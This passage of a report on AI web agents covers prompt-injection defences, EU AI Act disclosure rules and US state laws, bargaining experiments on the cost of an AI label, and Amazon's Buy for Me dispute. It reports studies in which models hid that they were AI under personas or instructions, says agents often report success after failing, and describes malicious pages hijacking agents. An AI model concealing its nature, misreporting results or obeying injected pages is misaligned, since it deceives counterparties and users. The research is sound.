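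Another approach is to separate trusted from untrusted text, treating the user's words as instructions and the page only as information. The experiment with Agent-E's planner supports this, but the separation can't be complete, because whether a request is legitimate depends on the task as well as on who wrote it. An agent booking a flight, for example, usually has to follow a website's instruction to "Enter your date of birth to continue."

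Limiting which sites an agent can visit and what data it receives reduces the damage from an attack, but doesn't make the model harder to fool. An agent that has never received a card number can't type it into a form. OpenAI's sign-in form protects passwords this way, and Shopify's tools don't let agents enter a new card. A list of permitted sites can keep an agent away from an attacker's own website, but not from a malicious review on a permitted marketplace. The list also makes the agent less useful. The agent that rebooked the Lisbon flight could not have used the guesthouse's website unless the traveller had thought to list it.

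Confirmation before payment gives the user a chance to notice an unwanted extra, such as one that raises the price of train tickets from 82 to 93.80 euros. It is less useful when a site steers the agent toward a worse product, because the order looks reasonable and neither the agent nor the user has seen the better product on page 40 of the results. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examines what human oversight adds on manipulative pages.

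Even a very good filter would leave many victims, because one page can reach many agents. If a filter stops 99% of attempts, a malicious page that 10,000 agents read will still hijack about 100 of them. Attackers can also test different versions of a page on a popular agent and publish the one that works. A spending limit enforced by the bank would hold even if a page misled or hijacked the agent, but the user could still lose the full amount allowed.

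## When the law requires an agent to say it is an AI

The guesthouse owner in the Lisbon example waived a charge because they thought the guest had written the agent's message. Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has required the provider of such an agent to ensure that people like the owner know they are dealing with an AI. American law mostly regulates the chatbots that businesses use with their customers, so it seldom requires a customer's own agent to disclose anything.

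### Article 50(1) and its four conditions

Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" (humans, not companies). Providers must design these systems so that the people concerned "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system", unless that is obvious. The European Commission's *Article 50* gives the current wording.

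The Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on the rule on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before it took effect. The guidelines, which form the European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), set out four conditions. The duty arises only when a system meets all of them:

1. It is an AI system. A traditional out-of-office reply doesn't count.
2. The provider intends it to interact, which requires a two-way exchange. One message and one reply are enough, and the AI may write first.
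3. The interaction is direct. If a support worker uses AI suggestions to write to a customer, the customer is dealing with the worker.
4. The other side is a human being. Exchanges between two AI systems fall outside the rule if their output is not meant to reach a person.

The rule applies only when an AI interacts directly with people. It doesn't apply when a user asks ChatGPT to draft an email to their landlord, reads the draft and sends it themselves, because the user is the one writing to the landlord. But a provider can't avoid the duty just by giving users a chance to review messages. Users must have "properly reviewed and sent" the AI's text as the main party to the conversation. If an agent writes 20 emails and the user approves them all with one click, a regulator would probably still expect the emails to disclose the agent.

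### What an agent has to disclose

Paragraph 31 of the guidelines covers any agent capable of interacting with people while it carries out a task, such as making bookings, managing correspondence, negotiating or buying. The agent must disclose that it is artificial and whom it acts for. The message to the guesthouse could begin, "This is an AI agent writing for Marta Keller, who has booked a room for Friday."

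Providers often can't know in advance whom an agent will interact with. In that case, the Commission wants them to build disclosure into the agent's architecture and instructions, so that the agent identifies itself wherever contact with a person is "reasonably likely". The duty also covers contact with people who represent a company, so the airline's support worker should receive the same information as the guesthouse owner. It applies too when an agent reaches people through other AI agents.

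An agent must also tell its own user that it is an AI, both at the start of every new interaction and at key steps such as asking for authorisation or reporting a result. For example, when the agent buying train tickets asks its user to approve a payment, the request should make clear that it comes from an AI. The same applies to any output the agent relies on from another AI system, because a user might otherwise assume that a promise from an airline's chatbot came from an employee.

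### When and how

The notice must reach each person no later than their first contact with the agent. If a second support worker takes over the chat, they need a notice too. The European Commission expects one prominent notice to be enough in most cases, but thinks reminders will probably be necessary where people are easily misled or the stakes are higher. Its examples include insurance, complaints handling and conversations with children or elderly people. An agent must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks or seems to have mistaken it for a human.

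Providers can choose the form of the disclosure. A written statement at the start of a chat, a label at the top of an email and a spoken sentence at the start of a call are all acceptable. A notice in the terms and conditions is not enough on its own, and neither is a hidden digital watermark or a distinctive tone on the telephone.

The word "assistant" is also too vague, because "I'm writing as Anna's assistant" could describe a human employee. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives "I am a digital assistant" as an example of an insufficient notice in its *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals* (2026). By the same reasoning, "This is Anna's dot" would probably be insufficient for anyone who hasn't heard of OpenAI's product.

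The exception for obvious cases is narrow. The provider must show that an average, reasonably well-informed and attentive member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they were dealing with an AI. People who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one when it writes to them. A coding tool sold only to professional developers can qualify, but a web agent that writes fluent emails to landlords and sellers almost certainly can't, because its audience is the general public, including people unfamiliar with AI.

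### Who carries the duty, and what a breach can cost

Article 50(1) places the duty on the provider alone. When someone uses a dot to find a flat, the provider is OpenAI. The AI Act imposes no obligations on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, but the provider's duty still applies. A business that uses someone else's agent also has no duty under Article 50(1), but it becomes a provider if it develops its own agent and puts it into service under its own name.

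Under the guidelines, providers must keep people informed for as long as the system is in use, whoever uses it. A provider that lets its agent obey the instruction "pretend to be me" would therefore have trouble showing that it had complied. The user may still be liable under other laws, such as those on fraud.

Providers outside the EU have the same duty if they offer their agents in the EU or if people there use the output. The Commission makes an exception for incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use of a system that its provider doesn't offer in the EU. Meta launched Muse only in the United States, but an American planning a holiday might have it write to a hotel in Lisbon. Meta could call that use incidental, but could hardly call it unforeseeable, because the agent can make travel plans.

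The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two amounts applies. Anyone affected, including a guesthouse owner who later finds out that an AI wrote a guest's message, can complain to the authorities.

National authorities do most of the enforcement. But the European Commission's AI Office is responsible when the same company provides both the agent and the general-purpose model behind it, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. This is the case for several of the best-known agents, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

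### Do the guidelines go too far?

The guidelines don't bind courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. When the European Commission approved the text in July, its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) stated that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once translations were ready. By 5 November, the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) offered them in 23 languages and described them as adopted. The duty in Article 50(1) didn't depend on their adoption and had applied since August.

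Two lawyers at the firm Stibbe object in Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* that paragraph 31 goes beyond the literal text of the Act. The Act covers systems "intended" to interact with people, while paragraph 31 covers agents "capable" of doing so. Another Commission page, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, keeps to the word "intended".

The Stibbe lawyers attribute the wider reading to the Commission's view that autonomous agents may come into contact with people even when that isn't their main purpose. The wider reading also makes the duty harder to avoid. If only the stated purpose counted, a provider could avoid the duty by describing its agent as a form-filling tool, even if the agent wrote to strangers.

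The choice of word probably makes little difference for most current products. The Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by its provider's advertising, and Meta advertises that Muse can negotiate. The objection is stronger when an agent sold only for research ends up in a support chat because a website offers no other way to get an answer.

The requirement to disclose the user seems more open to challenge. Article 50(1) requires only that people be informed that they are interacting with an AI system, not whom the system represents. The Commission justifies the addition on the grounds that people need to know who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for its actions. That aim is sensible, but a court could accept that the rule covers agents and still find that they don't have to name their users.

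Until a court rules, providers have good reason to follow the guidelines. In *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), the Irish law firm William Fry expects them to shape what supervisors demand from the start. AKOS has already adopted the "capable" reading. For agents built on their providers' own models, the Commission, which wrote the guidelines, is also the enforcer.

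### Labels on clicks and payments

Article 50(2) of the AI Act separately requires providers to put machine-readable marks on the text, images, audio and video their systems generate, so that software can recognise the content as artificial. When the law passed, it was unclear whether this duty extended to an agent's actions, such as clicking a button or making a payment.

*Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50* (Chan, 2025), a policy brief for the research organisation GovAI, argues that the EU AI Act's marking rule probably covers agents' actions. The Act's definition of an AI system gives examples of outputs, including "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments". A purchase fits that description because it changes the user's bank balance and causes a delivery. The list of examples is also open-ended, and many agents express their actions as text, which the marking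 rule covers.

Chan added that marks would serve the law's purpose. If agents like and share political posts, other users may mistake this activity for public opinion. Marks would help platforms measure the activity or filter it out. They would also be easy to add, because a web request is structured text and could carry an extra line such as "AI_generated: True". A digital signature could show which provider created the mark and whether anyone had altered it. But Chan acknowledged that anyone able to edit the request could delete the line, and that a platform might receive the mark without showing it to users.

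Under paragraph 63 of the guidelines, an action that people are not meant to perceive directly, such as "a web request or browser action", needs no mark. Messages that only machines read are also exempt, but text that an agent writes for people still needs a mark. Agents already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with this marking duty, but they got no extra time to comply with the disclosure duty in Article 50(1).

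The Commission's reason for the exemption is that marks are meant to help people tell artificial content from other content, and nobody sees a web request. This reasoning holds for an agent that opens a timetable, but it is weaker for Chan's example of a "like", because other users see the total go up even though they don't see the click. The exemption also means that Article 50(2) doesn't help shop operators identify orders placed by agents, so they have to rely on voluntary technical signals.

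### What American laws cover

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 50(1), and the state laws differ in whom they protect and from whom.

| Law | Who must disclose | When | Does it reach a user's agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law | Anyone using a bot | When deceiving someone to bring about a sale or influence a vote | Yes, but rarely |
| California companion chatbot law | The companion's operator | When the chatbot simulates a human-like relationship | Not if the agent only runs errands |
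| California chatbot law, from 2027 | Large businesses | When they use AI chatbots | Apparently not |
| Utah | Businesses dealing with consumers, and some licensed professionals | Mostly when the consumer asks | No |
| Maine | Anyone trading with consumers | When a reasonable consumer could take the AI for a human | Rarely |

California's bot law has been in force since July 2019. Under the text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, it is unlawful to use a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its "artificial identity". This applies only if the person using the bot does so to knowingly deceive the other about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a purchase or sale or influence a vote. A person who clearly and conspicuously discloses that the bot is a bot is not liable.

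Failing to disclose that an agent is an AI is therefore not a violation by itself. A user whose agent truthfully asks for a discount is not deceiving anyone about the content of the message, even if the seller thinks a human wrote it. But the law applies to "any person", so a private user could be liable, whereas under Article 50(1) only the provider is responsible.

The law is narrowed further by its definition of a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all or almost all "not the result of a person". An agent that sends occasional messages from its user's own account probably doesn't fit, because much of the account's activity is the user's own. A dot with its own email address, which OpenAI plans to offer, would come closer to meeting the definition.

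The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), which would widen the law, stalled in committee in August 2025. The state has concentrated on chatbots since then. Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025) describes a law on companion chatbots, which can maintain a relationship with a user over many conversations. The law has been in force since January 2026, and users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From 2027, large businesses will also have to disclose AI chatbots, according to Focal News' *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (2026). That requirement should cover an airline's chatbot, but not an AI agent that a passenger uses to communicate with it.

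Utah passed its disclosure law in 2024 and narrowed it in 2025. A business that uses generative AI to deal with a consumer must say so if the consumer clearly asks. People in licensed occupations, such as doctors, must disclose it without being asked in certain high-risk conversations. A private person using an agent to shop is the consumer, so the duty doesn't apply to them.

Maine's 2025 law prohibits anyone from using a chatbot in trade with a consumer in a way that could make a reasonable consumer believe they are dealing with a human, unless there is a clear notice. It applies even if the consumer doesn't ask whether they are dealing with an AI and nobody intends to mislead them. This makes it closer to the European rule, but it protects only consumers, not a landlord or shop that receives a message from a customer's agent. Someone whose agent regularly sells goods might have to notify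 buyers.

The federal Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts telephone calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the law, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Callers generally need prior consent to use an artificial voice when they call a mobile phone. FCC rules also require an artificial-voice message to begin by identifying who is responsible for the call. These rules aren't limited to businesses, so they can apply to a user's agent, but the 2024 ruling didn't require callers to disclose that a voice is AI. Under a June 2025 Supreme Court decision, trial courts don't have to accept the FCC's interpretation of the law.

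### Britain and South Korea

The United Kingdom has no general law requiring an AI to identify itself. Its consumer law prohibits traders from misleading consumers in ways that affect their decisions. This prohibition could apply to a shop that presents its chatbot as a human employee, but it doesn't apply to a private customer whose AI agent writes to the shop.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies that offer products based on generative AI to tell users in advance that the products run on AI. The users are the company's own customers, so the company must notify someone who signs up for its web agent, but the Act does not clearly require it to notify a stranger who gets an email from the agent.

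### Five cases

#### Filling in a form

When an agent registers its user with a dentist by entering a name, a date of birth and an insurance number, software receives the entries and there is no conversation. Article 50(1) therefore doesn't require a notice. The clicks and web requests don't need a machine-readable mark either.

An agent should say it is an AI in the first line of its message if the form has a message box and someone at the practice will reply to what it writes there, or if it is using a business's form to ask for a quote. In both cases, contact with a person is reasonably likely.

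In California, neither version breaks the bot law as long as the information is true.

#### Emailing a landlord

Suppose a user asks an agent to contact landlords and arrange viewings. Under the EU guidelines, each email should state near the top that an AI wrote it and for whom. Email counts as direct interaction even if the landlord answers two days later. If the agent only prepares drafts, and the user reads each one and sends it, no notice is needed.

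Californian law would rarely require a notice here. The law, as quoted by CalMatters, defines "online" communication by what appears on a public-facing website or application, so an ordinary email may not count. It is also unclear whether renting a flat is a purchase of "goods or services". A user who told the agent to pose as a human and invent a well-paid job would have the necessary intent to deceive, but the law might not cover the email or the rental. The lie could still have consequences under ordinary fraud or contract law.

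#### Bargaining with a private seller

Suppose an agent messages six sellers of second-hand bicycles for a user. Under the EU guidelines, it should tell each seller in its first message that it is an AI and whom it represents. This applies even if the buyer and seller are both private individuals, because the duty falls on the agent's provider. If a seller later asks, "Are you a real person?", the agent must answer truthfully.

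California's bot law is most likely to apply in this case. It covers attempts to bring about a "purchase or sale", so it protects sellers as well as buyers. If the user tells the agent to pass as human and falsely claim that another seller has offered the same bicycle for 300 dollars, the user intends to mislead the seller about both what the agent is and the content of its message. A court would still have to decide whether a sale between private individuals is a "commercial transaction" and whether the account is automated enough to be a bot.

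The result may be different if the user only asked for a good price and the model invented the competing offer. The user didn't knowingly deceive anyone, and the software can't have the intent the law requires. The seller would have been misled in the same way, but probably couldn't rely on the bot law.

#### A support chat that passes to a person

The EU rule doesn't require the traveller's agent to say it is an AI while it is messaging the airline's chatbot, provided that no person is meant to read the messages. The duty arises when the support worker joins. Airlines often transfer chats this way, so the agent's provider should expect contact with a person and design the agent accordingly.

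A notice at the start of the chat is a sensible precaution, because the agent may miss the handover to a human worker. But the worker may not scroll back to read it, and the deadline for disclosure is the worker's own first contact with the agent. The agent should therefore repeat the notice when the worker introduces themselves. If the chat has become a complaint, the guidelines give another reason for reminders.

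California's bot law has no similar exception for conversations with machines. Its definition of a "person" includes corporations, so messages to an airline's chatbot could count as communication with the airline. In practice this hardly matters, because a traveller who truthfully reports a cancelled flight isn't deceiving the airline about anything.

#### Telephoning a restaurant

If an agent with a synthetic voice calls a restaurant in Vienna to book a table, it should begin with something like "Hello, this is an AI calling for Ms Keller." If the waiter passes the phone to the manager, the agent should tell the manager too. A slightly robotic voice could replace this notice only if it left almost no doubt that the caller was an AI, even for people with little experience of AI.

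California's governor signed the bot law in 2018, a few months after Google demonstrated Duplex, but the law wouldn't have covered Duplex's telephone calls because they don't take place online. California also has a rule on automatic dialling devices which, according to the State Assembly's summary, requires a live human voice to introduce the call and ask whether the person agrees to hear a prerecorded message. This rule probably doesn't apply either to an agent that composes its answers during the conversation, because it isn't playing a prerecorded message.

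Under the federal rules, an agent calling a restaurant needs prior consent if the number is a mobile phone, but generally not if it is a business landline. An owner who advertises a mobile number for reservations has probably agreed to receive calls about them, though not necessarily from an artificial voice. On either line, the agent should say at the start who is responsible for the call. "I'm calling for Ms Keller" might satisfy that rule in San Francisco, but in Vienna the agent would also have to say that it is an AI.

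## Arguments and experiments on telling the other side

The guesthouse owner in the Lisbon example would probably want to know that an agent wrote the message, but the traveller has a reason not to say so. In the newest experiment, reported in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), players labelled as AI earned about 18% less than players labelled as human. Disclosure can therefore leave the user worse off, and the case for it depends on what the other side gains.

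### What a counterparty can do with the knowledge

People who know that an agent is writing to them can decide how far to trust it. A guest who writes "I've already cancelled with the airline" probably remembers doing so, but an agent may write the same thing after a cancellation that never went through, because agents often report success when they have failed. An owner who knows the message came from an agent can ask for a confirmation number before relying on the claim.

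A support worker who knows they are dealing with an AI agent can also ask for a person. If the only free seat is on a night flight with a long stopover, the worker may want the traveller's own answer rather than the model's guess.

Knowing that a request came from an agent also helps people guard against mass requests. A written enquiry used to be some evidence of interest, because writing it took time. If a user has an agent ask 20 plumbers for a quote, and each spends 15 minutes replying, they do five hours of work for a job that at most one of them will get. A plumber who knows that an agent sent the request can answer with a standard price list and save the detailed estimate for customers who follow up. The guesthouse owner can likewise send the agent the price and check-in time, and leave out the kind paragraph about the cancelled flight.

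Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure By Design*, add that people who don't know they are talking to an AI may share sensitive information or trust advice too readily. They also think people may start to treat every message with suspicion if anyone might be an undisclosed AI. In a survey for *RealityTest* (2026), a UK AI Security Institute project, 62.6% of 503 British adults said they had been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service.

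Without disclosure, counterparties have to guess whether they are dealing with an AI, and people bear the consequences of wrong guesses. *FEND* (2026) describes software that telephones people and tries to detect whether another AI has answered. Software that mistakes a person for a machine may talk over them or hang up. The other side's operator can also easily evade detection by changing the pacing of its AI's speech.

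### What the AI label costs in bargaining

Godazgar and colleagues had 2,234 people in the United States bargain online in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, a group had two minutes to divide 12 points, which were worth real money and lost value as time passed. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent as "Human" or "AI", but every player was human and nobody knew their own label. Because the researchers assigned the labels, they could attribute differences in treatment to the labels rather than to how well an AI bargains.

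In groups with both labels, "AI" players earned £0.725 a round on average and "Human" players £0.879. Some of this gap arose because "AI" players were included in the final deal less often (83.5% of rounds, against 88.2% for "Human" players), but about 71% of it came from worse terms in the deals that did include them. "Human" players with one opponent of each kind opened by offering 3.3 points to the "Human" and 2.4 to the "AI". The gap hardly changed over the ten rounds, even though players kept the same partners.

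The researchers told some groups that the AI players were independent agents, and others that a human might have delegated decisions to them. A web agent's user would hope for kinder treatment in the second case, because a person bears the loss. The gap was £0.160 a round for independent agents and £0.148 for delegates, a difference that could easily be chance. A modest benefit is still possible, but naming the user in a notice, as in "for Marta Keller", may do little to protect her.

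These players could only exchange numbers and were dividing a nearly fixed sum. A guesthouse owner with an empty room wants the booking, and so has more reason to treat an agent well. Godazgar and colleagues also cite studies in which the difference shrank or disappeared when the AI behaved fairly or the group shared cooperative norms.

### The two studies from 2019

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) used a game in which concealment can benefit both sides. They recruited 698 people to play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player gains by exploiting a cooperative partner, but two players who cooperate do better than two who don't. About half of the participants played with a human and the rest with a learning program. The researchers told some of each group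 the truth about whether their partner was a human or a program, and told the others the opposite.

The program won more cooperation than human partners did, but only from people who thought it was human. Telling people it was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, which cancelled the program's advantage. The researchers then told another 190 people that players tend to do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this made essentially no difference.

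A field experiment by Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), reported in *Machines vs. Humans*, found a much larger effect. They randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. The customers came from a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, and *Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes the calls as offers to renew loans. Chatbots that did not disclose that they were bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

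This experiment was more realistic than either game because it involved real purchases, but the bot worked for the seller. People have good reasons to get rid of an automated salesman that seldom apply to a shop dealing with an automated customer, so the 80% figure is a poor estimate of how much disclosure would hurt a web agent's user. Both 2019 studies also predate current language models. The sales calls were tightly structured, and the program in the prisoner's dilemma could not converse like a modern agent.

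Luo and colleagues found a smaller penalty among customers who had used AI before. This suggests the penalty may have shrunk as AI became familiar, although the 2026 bargaining results make it unlikely that it has vanished. Disclosing later in the call also helped sales, but a late notice defeats much of its purpose because the customer has already heard the pitch believing it came from a person.

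### Is the penalty a reason to keep quiet?

In the bargaining game, most of what the "AI" players lost went to the other players. Hiding an agent in that kind of negotiation transfers money to the user through the other side's mistake. The guesthouse owner's waived charge is a clear example. It was a gift, and people are entitled to choose who receives their gifts.

The prisoner's dilemma is a harder case because people who cooperated more with the bots also tended to earn more. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that people might reasonably accept being deceived if everyone did better as a result. An agent can't ask for permission during the interaction, because asking would reveal what it is. People would have to agree on a policy beforehand, as orchestras did when they began holding auditions behind a screen to prevent discrimination.

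But the jury at a screened orchestra audition knows that the player's identity is hidden. A marketplace could similarly tell all its members that any message might come from an AI, without saying which ones do. This would deceive nobody, but a seller wouldn't know when to check an agent's claims more carefully or ask for the buyer. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, quoted by Nature Middle East (2019) in response to the study, preferred a right to know in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. Even the narrower right would cover a guesthouse that gives up a night's income.

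Sellers might also charge agents more. In earlier tests by Bansal and colleagues, customers' agents usually accepted the first offer, so a seller who recognises an agent has a reason to start with a high price. None of the three experiments measured whether sellers do this. Not disclosing the agent would give the user little protection, since a seller may guess from replies that arrive within seconds at three in the morning. An agent that collects several offers before choosing would protect the user better.

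### Privacy and disability

A notice that says "I'm an AI agent writing for Marta Keller" reveals that the sender is an AI and names the user, and the name is the more sensitive detail. Someone who asks clinics about treatment for addiction may not want to identify themselves yet, and can make the same enquiry anonymously by telephone. An agent could write that it is an AI acting for a private individual and give the name only when the user books an appointment. The receptionist would still know how to treat the message, but the description may be too vague to satisfy the European Commission's guidelines.

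*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that organisations admit only registered agents, as a bank accepts only customers whose identity it has checked. The user would get a verifiable record of what the agent did in their name, which would help in a dispute over, say, an insurance claim. Requiring registration would be excessive for a question about opening hours.

Disclosure raises a more serious problem for people who delegate because of a disability, for example because a website doesn't work with their screen reader or because typing hurts. If businesses treat agents worse, other users can do the task themselves, but these users may not be able to. Exempting them from disclosure would require them to prove a disability to the provider, and the counterparty still wouldn't know it was dealing with an agent. It would be better to prohibit businesses from refusing or overcharging customers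 for using an agent as an aid, because this places the burden on the business. The notice need not mention the disability, and it reveals little about anyone's health as long as many people use agents for convenience.

Neither the 2026 bargaining study nor the two from 2019 compared disabled users with others, so the size of this harm is unknown. Disclosure could also benefit some disabled people. A caller who uses a speech synthesiser may sound like an AI and pause in unusual places. The more businesses rely on guessing whether a caller is an AI, the more often they are likely to hang up on that person.

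### Notices that nobody reads

Another objection is that notices don't work because people get used to them and stop paying attention. Gausen and colleagues accept that labels on a screen have this weakness. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can also leave the labels out.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) gives some grounds for optimism that people notice AI labels. Participants chatted with an AI about policy issues, and 97.8% of those who had seen a label beforehand remembered it. However, 29.5% of those who had seen no label also reported seeing one. If people in the labelled group who missed the label also reported seeing one at that rate, about 97% of the group would still have noticed it.

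The label told participants little, though, because 98% of those who saw no label still knew they had been talking to a chatbot. Other participants saw a notice that the chatbot intended to persuade them. Fewer remembered it (79.1%), but it made the chatbot less persuasive. A notice is more useful when it tells people something they don't already know. Someone selling a second-hand bicycle, for example, may need to know that the agent is trying to get the lowest price as much as they need to know that it is an AI. The participants saw their notice just before a single chat, but a support worker on the fortieth chat of the day may well skip it.

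Gausen and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't depend on labels. They would train models to disclose that they are AI whenever someone asks. The model may keep a role but must not claim to be human. It could answer yes to "Are you Marta's assistant?" but would have to answer "Are you a human?" by saying plainly that it is an AI.

A model's honesty when asked whether it is an AI helps only if people ask. For *RealityTest*, 784 people from 49 countries read or heard the end of an ambiguous conversation and gave the reply they would use to find out whether the other side was an AI. Only 31% of the replies included a direct question. Others used indirect tests, such as a request for a video call or a question about marriage, and 37% contained no explicit test. These people had been told to find out, whereas the guesthouse owner suspected nothing, so a model that is honest when asked would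 not have helped the owner.

### What models say when asked

AI models often don't disclose that they are AI even when asked directly. *RealityTest* put such questions to 17 text models in roles such as a bank's customer service agent. The share of answers that clearly disclosed an AI ranged from 8% to 92%, depending on the model. GPT-4o disclosed in 13% of its answers and the newer GPT-5.1 in 86%, but Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed in only 66%, compared with 92% for the earlier Claude Haiku 4.5. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model. Six speech models disclosed less often, in 10% to 57% of their answers.

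The researchers then varied the instructions for the best three models of each kind. The models disclosed that they were AI in 75 to 91% of answers when they had no role, and in 52 to 78% when they had one. Adding "Never say you are AI" reduced this to between 3 and 27%. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, found that three older models told to keep up a human persona never disclosed that they were AI, though the researchers asked each model five different questions 20 times.

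Giving a model a professional role has a similar effect, even without an instruction to hide that it is an AI. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked 16 models how they had acquired their expertise. Without a professional role, nearly every answer acknowledged being an AI. When the models played a neurosurgeon, financial adviser, musician or shop owner, only 36.2% of answers did, and some described medical training the model had never had. Diep didn't ask "Are you an AI?", so the answers that failed to acknowledge it were more often omissions than denials.

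A web agent that writes in its user's name has a role similar to those in these tests, and "write as if you were me" is close to an instruction to hide that it is an AI. None of the tests used agents writing for users, and all the models are older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, but the results give providers a reason to test disclosure with the instructions their product uses. A specific instruction also helps. When Diep added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon role, disclosure rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. Even with the specific instruction, a third of answers didn't disclose that they came from an AI, so a provider that wants a notice in every first message would do better to have the harness insert it.

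### What providers disclose by default

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used or commercially important agents, including browser agents, chat products and tools for businesses. For 21 of them, the researchers found no documentation that the agent tells users or third parties by default that it is an AI. Providers of business tools generally left disclosure to the companies that bought them.

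The researchers read public documents and did not test what the agents wrote to people. Some of the 21 may disclose even though their documentation doesn't mention it, and an agent with a written policy may not follow it. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the survey also describes the market on 31 December 2025, seven months before the EU's disclosure rule took effect. It is good evidence that few providers had made disclosure a stated feature by then, but it does not show how many agents now fail to disclose.

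Digital Commerce 360 (2026) points out that undisclosed agents make it harder for shops to detect fraud and to work out who is responsible when an order goes wrong. Small American retailers ran into both problems a few weeks before the Index came out.

### Amazon's "Buy for Me"

When Amazon launched its Buy for Me agent in April 2025, it explained that a shopper taps an item under the heading "Shop brand sites directly" and the agent orders it from the other company's shop. By January 2026, the selection had grown from about 65,000 items to more than 500,000. Some of the shops had never agreed to take part.

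Some merchants learned from incoming orders that Amazon's AI tool was offering their products. Around Christmas, Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business in Virginia, noticed a flurry of orders from email addresses made up of gibberish followed by "buyforme.amazon". She told Bloomberg that she didn't worry at first because she was getting customers, according to The Star's *Amazon AI tool blindsides merchants by offering products without their knowledge* (2026). Angie Chua, whose Californian stationery brand had avoided Amazon since 2016, received orders for products that were out of stock or that she had stopped selling. Amanda Stewart's children's clothing shop had received about 16 such orders since November, and she had shipped some before she realised where they came from, according to Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products* (2026).

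Then customers began to complain. One of Burzio's customers had ordered a softball-sized stress ball from Amazon's listing and received the smaller one her shop sells. "We fulfilled the order exactly how it came to us," she said, but the customers wanted refunds from her. When she called Amazon, a representative asked for a seller account number, which she didn't have, and suggested she open an account and pay $39 a month for support.

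Chua had to cancel orders and refund customers, and one of her vinyl stickers appeared on Amazon with a photograph of trousers. Sammy Gorin, an artist in New York, bought one of her own products through Amazon from the password-protected wholesale section of her site. She feared that ordinary shoppers would see her wholesale prices or place tax-exempt orders for which she might be liable. Stewart had to reassure a supplier that bans sales on Amazon. Merchants who used Shopify said its software had flagged the agent's purchases as possible fraud.

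Amazon replied that it was testing the programme, that it had received positive feedback, and that it promptly removed any business that asked by email. It didn't say why it had enrolled sellers without telling them. By 6 January, 187 merchants had filled in a survey that Chua set up for businesses whose products Amazon had listed without asking. Those answers come from people with a complaint, so they don't show how often Buy for Me gets an order wrong.

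The email address on the orders indicated their origin, but sellers saw it only once an order had arrived, and they couldn't learn from it what Buy for Me was or whom to contact about a mistake. A clear notice with each order would have let Stewart cancel before shipping and Burzio send complaints to the right company. It would not have prevented the mix-up over the stress ball, because the error was already in Amazon's listing. To prevent that, Amazon would have had to contact the shops before listing their products. Burzio could then have corrected the description, Gorin could have closed off her wholesale pages, and Chua could have said no.

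Much of the merchants' anger was about consent and would have remained if Amazon had employed people to place the orders. Amazon had set a stricter standard for other companies two months earlier, when it said in its dispute with Perplexity over the Comet browser that shopping agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions" about whether to take part.

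## How an agent identifies itself to a website

Amazon's demand that shopping agents operate openly can work only if websites can recognise them. Disclosure informs people that they are dealing with an AI, but a website's software needs identification in the form of a machine-readable signal. EU law doesn't require agents to mark their clicks or web requests, so identification depends on what providers choose to send and what website operators can work out themselves.

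### Why a site may see only the customer

If an agent in the user's browser searches for train tickets to Graz, the railway receives the same request as if the user had clicked, with the same cookie and browser name. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) warns that such agents may be indistinguishable from the customer. The railway can still look for unusual pointer movements or unusual timing between pages.

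A remote agent is easier to recognise as automated, but a website can't tell whom it is working for. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, makes this complaint in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026). If one person uses a remote agent to place fraudulent orders and a shop blocks the agent's network address, the shop may also block honest customers whose agents share that address.

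### Names, addresses and behaviour

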